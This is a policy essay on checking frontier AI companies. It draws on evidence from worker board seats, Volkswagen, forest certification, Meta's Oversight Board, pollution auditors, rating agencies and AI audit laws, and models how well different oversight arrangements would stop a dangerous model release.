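*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) offers three explanations for the small effects: the laws give workers little authority, workers in these countries already have a lot of informal influence, and unions and other institutions may serve much the same purpose. If the first explanation is right, seats with more authority might have larger effects.

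### From a third of the seats to half

On a supervisory board of twelve, four directors elected by workers need three of the shareholders' directors to join them to win a vote, while six need only one. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats, but the chair, who generally represents shareholders, can break a tie. Under this arrangement, which economists call quasi-parity, the shareholders' directors can still defeat the workers' directors by staying united.

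Giving workers half the seats may cost shareholders money. *Class Struggle Inside the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2002) found that the stock market valued companies where workers held half the board seats 26% lower than companies where they held a third. However, *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2016) concluded that shareholders were no better or worse off. Both papers compare companies on either side of the 2,000-employee threshold, so their evidence is less convincing than the comparison of companies founded just before and after August 1994.

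Kim and his colleagues also found that when an industry was doing badly, companies where workers held half the board seats protected skilled employees from layoffs. In exchange, those employees earned about 3.3% less. Unskilled manual workers got no such protection, even though the worker directors were supposed to represent them too.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Employee Board Representation and Capital Investment* that equal representation made growing companies quicker to invest in new opportunities and shrinking companies slower to cut back. Worker directors also seemed less interested in growth where the business was risky. This is some reason to hope that employees on an AI company's board would be cautious, but the risk here was to the company and its jobs. Releasing the hospital model could endanger patients while posing little risk to the company's employees, who might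 resist abandoning a product they had spent a year building.

It also matters which workers get elected. Budde, Dohmen and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Representatives*, studied works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff in individual German workplaces. Electing blue-collar representatives reduced the number of workers who lost their jobs involuntarily, apparently because these representatives cared more about job security than white-collar ones did. An AI company's employees might elect a safety researcher or a salesman, and the two would probably vote differently on the hospital model.

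These studies measured what happened to workers, investors and companies. None of them measured whether worker directors protect people outside the company.

### Volkswagen's worker and state directors

In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion.

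Few large companies gave other interests as much power as Volkswagen did. Workers' representatives held ten of the twenty seats on its supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, held 20% of the votes and appointed two of the other ten directors, so the workers and the state together had a majority. A special law required two-thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory, so the worker directors could veto a move by themselves.

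On an unfavourable reading, these directors had joined the insiders. Diesel sales supported jobs in Lower Saxony, so managers, workers and the state government all wanted the company to grow, while the people who breathed the exhaust had no representative on the board. In April 2015 the chairman, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to push out the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The head of the works council and the state's premier, Stephan Weil, backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned instead. Five months later Winterkorn had to resign over the emissions fraud.

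Volkswagen also had a history of capture, in which overseers come to serve the company they are meant to check. Years before the diesel scandal, its managers had paid Klaus Volkert, then head of the works council and a member of the supervisory board, about €2 million in secret bonuses, and had also paid for trips with prostitutes. A German court sentenced Volkert to prison in 2008. The state government also had trouble staying independent of the company. In October 2015, Weil's office let Volkswagen check a speech about the scandal before he gave it to the state parliament. Weil defended the review as a way to avoid factual and legal mistakes.

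On the more favourable reading, the worker and state directors could not stop a fraud they didn't know about, and no court has found that they knew. The shareholders' directors did not stop it either, and Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary, whose parent had no worker directors, later pleaded guilty to a crime over its own diesel emissions. Volkswagen's workers also had a good selfish reason to prevent the fraud, because they could lose their jobs if the company was fined several billion euros.

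The favourable reading explains the fraud better, since directors with a motive to object can't do so if they don't know about it. But it leaves open what the directors would have done if an engineer had told them. They might have demanded that Volkswagen stop, or agreed to fix the next model quietly and say nothing about the cars already on the road. The second choice would have protected jobs as long as nobody found out.

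The worker directors' power was much clearer where jobs were openly at stake. Volkswagen threatened to close German factories in 2024, but that December it agreed with the union to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory layoffs or immediate closures. In return, the union accepted lower pay growth. This exchange resembles the insurance that Kim and his colleagues describe.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for an environmental nonprofit, found Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving its cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment inside. They could do this without a seat on Volkswagen's board because they needed only a car. Outsiders would need an AI company's permission to test an unreleased model, so a hospital's representative on the board would be more useful if her seat came with the right to send in her own testers.

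### A veto for environmental groups

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives outsiders a stronger position than German workers have. Timber companies, environmental groups and social organisations founded it in 1993 to set standards for managing forests and label wood from forests that meet them. Each member belongs to one of three chambers. The economic chamber includes timber companies and retailers, the social chamber unions and Indigenous peoples' organisations, and the environmental chamber conservation groups.

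Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has. Members from richer countries have half of each chamber's votes, and members from poorer countries have the other half. A motion to change policy needs a majority in every chamber, so the environmental groups could block a weaker standard by themselves even if a thousand new timber companies joined. Timber companies can also block a stricter one, so the rule favours the existing standard.

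The evidence on what this achieves in forests is mixed. A 2018 study by Allen Blackman and colleagues compared certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and found no clear effect on deforestation. In 2024, Joeri Zwerts and colleagues reported on camera traps in fourteen logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified. The cameras recorded large mammals more than twice as often in the certified areas, where companies had done more to close old logging roads and keep poachers out. Companies that seek certification may already be better managed, and neither study can separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of having a standard at all.

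A veto over the FSC's standard also doesn't give its holders control over logging. The FSC relies on auditors whom the timber companies choose and pay, and a company that finds the standard too strict can leave or use a rival label. Greenpeace International left the FSC in 2018 because it thought certification was failing to protect forests consistently. AI companies could likewise join a body that gave hospitals a veto over safety standards, then leave when the hospital model was ready.

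### Forty other bodies

The FSC is one of many organisations in which companies and their critics jointly set standards. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the nonprofit MSI Integrity, reviewed forty of them after a decade of research. Each had a governing body with several kinds of member, international standards that affected human rights, and some way to check that companies complied. The report examined what the standards covered, how the organisations monitored companies and handled complaints, and what evidence there was that they had made a difference.

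MSI Integrity concluded that "this grand experiment has failed". According to the passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*, multi-stakeholder initiatives did not effectively hold companies accountable, protect people from abuses or help victims get a remedy. MSI Integrity did think they could help companies and their critics learn from each other and build trust. Learning and trust would be only a modest benefit to someone whose hospital has lost its computer systems.

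MSI Integrity ran a series of responses with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, including one that argued against giving up on these bodies yet ("Not so fast"). A defender could fairly object that examining the bodies' procedures does not show how many abuses would have occurred without them. A complaints office that rarely helps anyone is good evidence that victims are not getting a remedy, but weaker evidence that the standards changed nothing, since some companies may have improved their factories before anyone complained.

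The review mostly criticized voluntary oversight from outside the company, so it doesn't condemn every form of shared control. MSI Integrity planned to spend its next years promoting businesses that put workers and communities at the centre of their governance. That gives it a reason to prefer seats inside companies, and the same decade of scrutiny of those seats would have been useful.

### Meta's Oversight Board

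In 2020, Meta created an Oversight Board of outside experts to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. According to Quartz (2026), Meta must follow the Board's decisions on content but only has to respond to its policy recommendations. For example, Meta must restore a photograph if the Board orders it to, but it can keep the rule behind the removal even if the Board says the rule is bad.

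Meta has nonetheless followed much of the advice. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that the Board made more than 300 recommendations in about five years and that Meta implemented 75% of them. That is more than one might expect for non-binding advice. But the figure counts a clearer notice to users the same as a rule that affects billions of posts, and a company can reach 75% by accepting the easy suggestions and refusing the difficult ones.

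The Board had little influence over a much larger decision. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began dismantling Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxing its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. In April, three months later, the Board criticised Meta for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. A similar board at an AI company might be able to correct individual answers from the hospital model but have no say in whether the company released it.

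Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has put in. In May 2026 the Board's co-chair announced new funding to keep it running through 2028 (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). CNA put the amount at $13 million. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. If that promise covers the Board until the end of 2027, the new money would pay for 2028 at less than half the old rate. Quartz, citing Engadget, reports that Meta had transferred only half of the $13 million while the two sides discussed the Board's future.

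Meta had also considered ending the funding, according to a Platformer report cited by Social Media Today. The trust therefore keeps Meta from punishing the Board this year, but Meta can still give it a smaller budget three years later. Members who want the Board to survive have a reason to avoid making Meta regret paying for it.

The Oversight Board depends on Meta for its powers and its next budget, but so far it has still been willing to criticize the company publicly. In June 2026 the Board said that Meta's process for banning accounts raised "serious questions" about fairness, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In October its co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of the Brazilian elections and of an Instagram account belonging to "No Kings", a protest movement against Donald Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). *Oversight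 board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals.

### What a seat for hospitals would need

| Body | Strongest power | Who picks the representatives | Who pays | Do outsiders at risk have a seat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German worker directors | A minority vote, or half the votes without the tie-break | Workers | The company | No |
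| Volkswagen's worker and state directors | A majority if they agree; workers can veto moving a factory | Workers and the state government | The company | Only through the state |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Each chamber can block a change in the standards | The members of each chamber | Mostly certified companies, through fees | Some, through the social and environmental chambers |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Overturning a decision about a particular post | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the others | Meta, through a trust | No, though users can appeal |

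Representatives had the clearest effect where they could block something specific that their group cared about. Volkswagen's workers could stop a factory from moving, and the FSC's environmental groups can stop timber companies from weakening the standard. A director representing hospitals on an AI company's board would therefore gain more from a veto over models that testers had flagged as dangerous to hospitals than from one ordinary vote in twelve. The veto would work only if the company couldn't get around it. Unilever got around Ben & Jerry's board when it sold the Israeli ice cream business over the board's objections.

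If the company chose the director who represents hospitals, it could look for a hospital executive who was enthusiastic about AI and hoped to buy the company's products. This would be harder if hospitals elected the director and the company let them see how she had voted.

Pay is easier to arrange. German unions require their members on supervisory boards to give most of their directors' fees to a foundation, so a worker director has less to lose by opposing management. An AI company could put ten years of funding for the hospital director and her testers into a trust at the start, so it couldn't cut her budget if she blocked its most profitable model. Volkert's bonuses suggest the company should also ban any other payments to her.

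Deciding who gets a seat is much harder. The hospital model might also help criminals attack water companies, banks or schools, including ones in countries where the company has no office. If the company trained the model to refuse any request involving hospitals, the hospital director could honestly approve the release, and the criminals could attack the water supply instead. Similarly, Kim and his colleagues found that board seats for workers in Germany protected skilled workers but left unskilled workers exposed. Adding a director for every group at risk would make the board too large to work, while a single director for the general public would have no particular group to hold her to account.

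## Do several overseers check a company better than one?

A company can answer to several separate overseers, such as a safety committee, an outside auditor and a government agency, instead of giving every group at risk a seat on one board. How much safer this makes the company depends largely on whether it needs approval from all of them or only one.

Suppose two overseers examine the hospital model independently, and each has a 0.6 probability of refusing a dangerous release. If both must approve, the release goes ahead only when neither refuses, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they stop it with probability 0.84. If the company needs only one approval and can ask the other overseer after a refusal, only two refusals stop the release. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is worse than with a single overseer. If the two always make the same mistakes, the probability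 of stopping the release is 0.6 under either rule, the same as with one overseer.

Most overseers share some mistakes. Suppose two overseers read the same company test report, which leaves out the danger 30% of the time. When the report includes it, each has an independent 86% chance of refusing, so each alone would stop 60% of dangerous releases. If both must approve a release, they stop about 69%, compared with 84% if they shared no mistakes and each still stopped 60% alone. An extra overseer therefore helps more if they test the model themselves.

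### Auditors whom the factory pays

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Strict auditors could expect to lose customers, so a factory could look for a lenient one even though it needed only one report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and randomly chose about half to test a different system. Instead of letting these factories pick their auditors, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

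Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, they reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, while the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and became more honest only where the new rules applied. The factories responded by polluting less, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

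Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the rules changed the auditors' behaviour. But the researchers changed several rules together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking away the factories' choice of auditor. The auditors also had the backing of a regulator who could punish polluters. And soot is much easier to measure than the danger of the hospital model. A technician can measure the same chimney again, whereas two honest testers might disagree about whether criminals could use a model to shut down a hospital.

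### A third rating agency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, took a larger share. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared ratings across industries and years in which Fitch's market share differed. Where Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less correlated with the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting defaults.

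If competition caused this, the two-overseer example is too optimistic about shopping, because it assumes each overseer stays as strict as before. Two overseers competing for the company's fee might each refuse only half of dangerous releases, and together they would stop 25% of them.

Researchers disagree about whether competition caused the higher ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no link with higher ratings after allowing for other differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. It found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Competition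 between overseers is therefore risky when the company they judge is also their customer, though it is not always harmful.

A third rating can weaken the check even if all three agencies are honest. Many investors' rules use the lower of two ratings but the middle one of three. Under the same rule in the hospital model, a single refusal stops a release when there are two overseers but not when there are three. If each overseer independently has a 0.6 chance of refusing, adding a third and requiring a majority to refuse lowers the chance of stopping the release from 0.84 to about 0.65.

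### Bank examiners who take turns

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting state-chartered American banks. They apply the same rules and grade each bank's safety. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, inspections come every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and condition.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010, for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The calendar decided who came next, so differences in grades were unlikely to arise because federal examiners saw worse banks. Federal examiners lowered grades almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly undid this by raising grades more often. Banks whose state examiners were relatively lenient were also more likely to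 get into severe trouble later.

The economists attributed the leniency to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no evidence that corruption, including the hope of a job at a bank, explained it. An overseer can therefore be too lenient without having been captured. California might likewise be lenient towards OpenAI and Anthropic because both employ many people there, though its attorney general has been willing to sue OpenAI.

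Having overseers take turns suits banks better than AI releases. A bad loan may stay on a bank's books for years, so the stricter examiner will probably see it. But if the lenient overseer is on duty when the company asks to release the hospital model, and approves it, a stricter one cannot undo an attack that has already happened. The order of overseers can also have lasting effects at banks. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) reports that banks that examiners identified as troubled early in the 2008 financial crisis were more likely to get extra scrutiny throughout it.

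A state bank can't choose its next examiner, but it can get a different regulator by changing its charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator with a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

### Harder to buy, slower to decide

Splitting up oversight can also make overseers harder to corrupt. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) considered regulators who might hide what they know in exchange for a favour. They showed that dividing the work between regulators could protect against capture, even if none of them cared about the public.

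As a simplified example, suppose a company would make $10 million if it could hide two flaws, $2 million if it could hide only one, and nothing if both came out. A single regulator who found both could demand up to $10 million to keep quiet, so the government would have to offer him at least that much to be honest. Now suppose two regulators each look for one flaw, and neither knows what the other has found. A regulator who wants to be certain the company will accept his price can ask for only $2 million, because the other flaw may come out anyway. The government could then keep both honest for $4 million.

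Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making such safe offers. A bolder regulator might ask for $8 million, hoping the other flaw stayed hidden. If the two regulators agreed to act together, they could again demand $10 million.

Keeping overseers apart also makes it harder for them to recognise a danger. One might know that the hospital model is good at finding weaknesses in medical software, while another knows that users can easily switch off its safeguards. Either fact alone might not justify a halt. It would be safer for them to share their findings but keep separate budgets and powers to refuse, so that a company could not silence both by winning over one.

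Separate overseers can also make a company less productive. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that dividing powers between two regulators left a firm with less profit from its private information but also reduced economic efficiency. For an AI company, the most obvious drawback is delay. If two overseers each need six weeks and work in turn, testing takes 12 weeks. They will also block more safe models. If each independently refuses 10% of safe models, a company that needs both approvals will have 19% of its safe models refused.

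When overseers share responsibility, each may search less carefully because he expects the others to catch the danger. If adding a second overseer reduced each one's chance of refusing from 0.6 to 0.37, the two together would be no better than one working alone. After an attack on a hospital, the auditor could say he had checked only whether the company followed its own rules, the safety committee could say it had relied on the auditor, and the agency could say it had no power to intervene. To prevent this, somebody has to decide in advance who must test for which danger.

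### Audits that the company buys

American states have begun to require outside audits of AI companies, in addition to oversight by the companies' own boards and committees. The strictest of these laws is SB 315, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in July and that, unlike California's and New York's earlier frontier AI laws, it requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. The audits begin in 2028.

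The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the company publishes and any other material reasonably needed for the audit, though the company may make the auditor read this material at its offices and forbid note-taking. The company must then publish the auditor's report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but it may first redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger security.

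A fixed fee prevents the company from paying more for a favorable report, but the company can still hire somebody else next year. Gujarat's auditors faced much the same pressure before the experiment.

The auditor assesses only whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include following the safety framework it wrote for itself. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass even if its model is unsafe. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, and it covers expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might leave out the hospital model if criminals directed the model at every stage of an attack on hospital computers, even if more than 50 patients died.

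Nobody can use SB 315 to stop a release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the hospital model earned $4 billion a year, $1 million would be about two hours' revenue.

The law does help a company's own overseers learn about dangers. The company must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers to it, and must share those reports with its directors every quarter, except with any director accused in the report. A company that breaks its own framework can also face a penalty. If OpenAI wrote into its framework that no model may be released while its Safety and Security Committee objects, managers who ignored the committee would be breaking Illinois law as well as a contract.

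California signed two more laws in September, neither of which requires any company to undergo an audit. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for recognising expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers need not use one. A company that does may choose the organisation and pay it market rates, again with a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The organisation must report to the state each year on its methods and funding, but not on its findings about a particular company's models.

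An earlier draft of the law gave companies a much stronger reason to shop for approval. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models, and a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Certifiers could have competed for developers who wanted legal protection, much as rating agencies compete for borrowers. In the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. A company might still commission two audits and publicise the more favourable one, though a hospital that sued might obtain the other in court.

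The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove an auditor from the register, so auditors have something to lose by being dishonest. But the auditor's report goes to the company, and the law does not provide for routine repeat tests like Gujarat's, so the state may not discover that a report was too favorable.

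### Washington's voluntary checks

The federal government has relied more on cooperation than on published rules. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would keep its framework for vetting frontier models private and that companies could choose whether to take part. Government testers have no reason to compete for a company's fee, so they could give a useful second opinion. But outsiders can't tell what the tests cover, or whether a company released a model that did badly on them.

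Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Publishing the rules would let smaller labs prepare for the same tests as their larger rivals.

In September, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a worrying test result before managers summarised it for the board, and so would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the board. But if the company invites the evaluator, it can presumably choose who that is and end the invitation. The evaluator would be a much better check if he reported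 directly to Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's committee and only they could remove him.

Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company can presumably choose its own auditor and decide how much power to give the committee.

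A new committee would make more difference at some of these companies than at others. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees, and another at OpenAI could make it less clear who has the final say. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have no guardians, so a committee with real power to refuse releases could be a significant change. At Meta, though, Mark Zuckerberg could still vote its members off the board.

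### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a stronger power. Under its AI Act (2024), the European Commission oversees general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It gained the power to enforce the rules for these models in August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must notify the Commission that they have such a model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk to the Union, it can require access to the model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so.

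The Commission can then ask a company to reduce the danger, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3% would be about $2 billion, far more than Illinois could collect for a single violation.

The company does not choose the Commission as its overseer or pay it for each test, so it can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. But the AI Act does not require developers to get approval before they release a general-purpose model. The Commission would probably act only after criminals had access to the hospital model, and its order would apply only in Europe. The company could keep selling the model in America, and someone there could use it to attack a hospital in Paris.

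### Vetoes, advice and shopping

| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseer? | Who pays? | What does the overseer see? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | Unredacted materials; the state gets a redacted report | Nobody; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nobody |
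| California AB 1405 | The company, from a state register | The company | What the audit covers; the report goes to the company | Nobody |
| Federal vetting | The government | Presumably the government | What participating companies share under unpublished rules | Nobody, by law |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Potentially unreleased models and internal tests | Nobody, unless the company agrees |
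| White House accord | Presumably the company | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | A board committee, if the company gives it that power |
| EU AI Act | EU law names the Commission | The public | Documents, and the model itself during an evaluation | The Commission, in Europe and probably after release |

Only the EU's arrangement lets an outside body stop a company from offering a model, and it applies only in Europe. The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI give them no such power. The company's own overseers therefore remain the main check on a launch in the United States, and most of the other arrangements can only give those overseers information or embarrass the company.

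SB 813 gives the company the most freedom to shop for a favourable audit, because the company can decide whether to be audited at all. SB 315 requires an audit but still lets the company choose the auditor, and the accord probably does too. Shopping for an auditor is less dangerous than the example in which one approval is enough, because an auditor's approval doesn't entitle the company to release anything. A favourable audit could still do harm if it reassured the people who can refuse a release.

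Suppose OpenAI's committee would stop 60% of dangerous releases by itself. The committee then hires an auditor who detects 60% of them, and it refuses every release he warns about. When he finds nothing, it relaxes and refuses only 30% of the time. Together they stop 72% of dangerous releases. If managers instead chose a lenient auditor who detected only 20%, and the committee trusted him just as much, the two would stop only 44%, fewer than the committee would stop alone.

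Illinois could reduce this danger without creating a new agency. SB 315 already lets the state charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. The legislature could use the same system to collect auditors' fees, then have the emergency management agency assign auditors at random and hire other auditors to repeat some of the tests. The company would still pay, but it would no longer be the auditor's customer. Auditors should also send their full reports to whoever can halt the model, before its release and without going through the managers who want to release it.

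## What changes when there are only a few companies

To assign auditors at random, Illinois would need many people who understand the most capable AI models and have no ties to the companies that build them. With about five such companies in the United States, many of the people who understand these models have worked for or advised one of the companies, or own shares in one.

Madison thought small societies had a similar problem. In Federalist No. 10 he argued that a smaller society contains fewer distinct interests, so a majority will more often want the same thing. He thought such a majority would also find it easier to "concert and execute their plans of oppression".

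Part of this applies to AI companies. Five chief executives can easily meet, and they may not even need to. The Justice Department's *Guideline 3* warns that firms in a concentrated market can weaken competition just by watching and responding to one another.

But Madison feared a majority that outvotes everyone else, and the AI companies are a small minority of rivals. All five might lobby against liability for attacks on hospitals while trying to win each other's customers. Both could harm patients, because joint lobbying may keep regulation weak and competition may lead the companies to rush their testing.

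Madison's argument that opposing interests can check each other applies better to the boards than to the developers they oversee. The boards need members whose interests differ from the developers', but in a small industry the same investors, customers and experts can be involved with both.

### Investors and suppliers with several stakes

Google and SpaceX both compete with Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Google also owns part of it. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Draft prospectus figures that thezvi quotes show Anthropic paying Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing.

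These overlapping stakes don't always give investors a reason to favour a release. Suppose halting the hospital model costs one laboratory $5 billion in value, and its main rival gains $4 billion of that (both figures are invented). An investor with 10% of the first laboratory loses $500 million, while an investor with 10% of each loses only $100 million and has less reason to fight the guardians. The second investor would also lose money on both holdings if an attack on a hospital made customers distrust both laboratories.

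He would object much more if both laboratories slowed down together, because no rival would pick up the lost business. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, is in a similar position. It can sell one laboratory's unwanted chips to another, but it loses sales if they all need fewer. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) points out that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already dissented two days before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Huang may disagree about the danger, but he also has more to lose from a general slowdown than from a halt at any one customer.

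### Directors who are customers

David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, two chief executives whose banks use OpenAI's products, joined both of its boards in July. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took their appointment as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. Not For Private Gain considers a majority of OpenAI's directors "entangled" with its business, as customers or through other interests in the sector, although Altman is the only director who works at OpenAI.

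As a customer, BNY wants better products, but as a bank it is also an obvious target for criminals with a powerful hacking tool. Vince therefore has a selfish reason to worry about a model like the hospital model. OpenAI could weaken that reason by giving BNY early access to repair its own systems. Hospitals, which have no director on OpenAI's board, might still be waiting for the same access.

In an industry of a hundred companies, OpenAI could look for bankers who bought their AI elsewhere. With only five companies, a banker who isn't OpenAI's customer may well be a customer of Anthropic or Google, and so have a reason to want OpenAI's release delayed whether or not it is dangerous.

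### The same few experts

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. In 2023 Anthropic named him one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left the trust in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he still advises. Since September 2026 he has also sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

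The case for appointing Christiano is that very few people could do the job as well. An SSC member who can't interpret a test result has to ask the managers what it means, because the committee has no known staff of its own. Christiano has evaluated frontier models for the government, so he knows what a good test looks like and which excuses to distrust. Having overseen one company may also make him better at overseeing another. If OpenAI's managers told him a safeguard was impractical, he might know that Anthropic already used it.

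Recusal deals with the conflict of interest by giving up some expertise. Because Christiano oversees OpenAI's models, the government has lost his help with Google's as well.

Experts in a small industry also have more to lose by offending people. An expert who makes enemies at two of five companies has fallen out with 40% of the leading employers in his field, compared with 2% if there were a hundred. And experts who trained and worked together may overlook the same dangers. METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, began as a team inside Christiano's research centre.

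The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges a closer tie: METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article is hostile to Anthropic, and it acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. People who already distrust Anthropic will find METR's approval less reassuring because of these ties, though a marriage doesn't prove that an evaluator is lenient.

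### When one company's caution helps its rivals

Even excellent guardians may leave the public no safer if customers move to a less careful company. Suppose four companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none does is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 34.4%. The table shows what happens if one company gets a guardian who removes its risk completely. All the numbers are invented.

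| What the other three companies do | Risk at each of the three | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10% | 27.1% |
| They take the careful company's business and hurry | 13% | 34.1% |
| They copy some of its restraint | 7% | 19.6% |

If the three rivals' risk rises to just over 13%, the perfect guardian has achieved nothing. If it falls to 7%, she has done more good at the other companies than at her own.

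One guardian can also reduce the risk more when there are fewer companies. If there were twenty companies, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance of a disaster would be about 33%. A perfect guardian at one of them would reduce it by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 in the case with fewer companies.

Anthropic has reacted in both ways. When it dropped its pledge to pause in February, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic weakened its own rule because it feared the outcome in the second row of the table.

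Amodei has also said that restraint can spread from one company to another. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. Thezvi worries that some recruits may praise the practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully.

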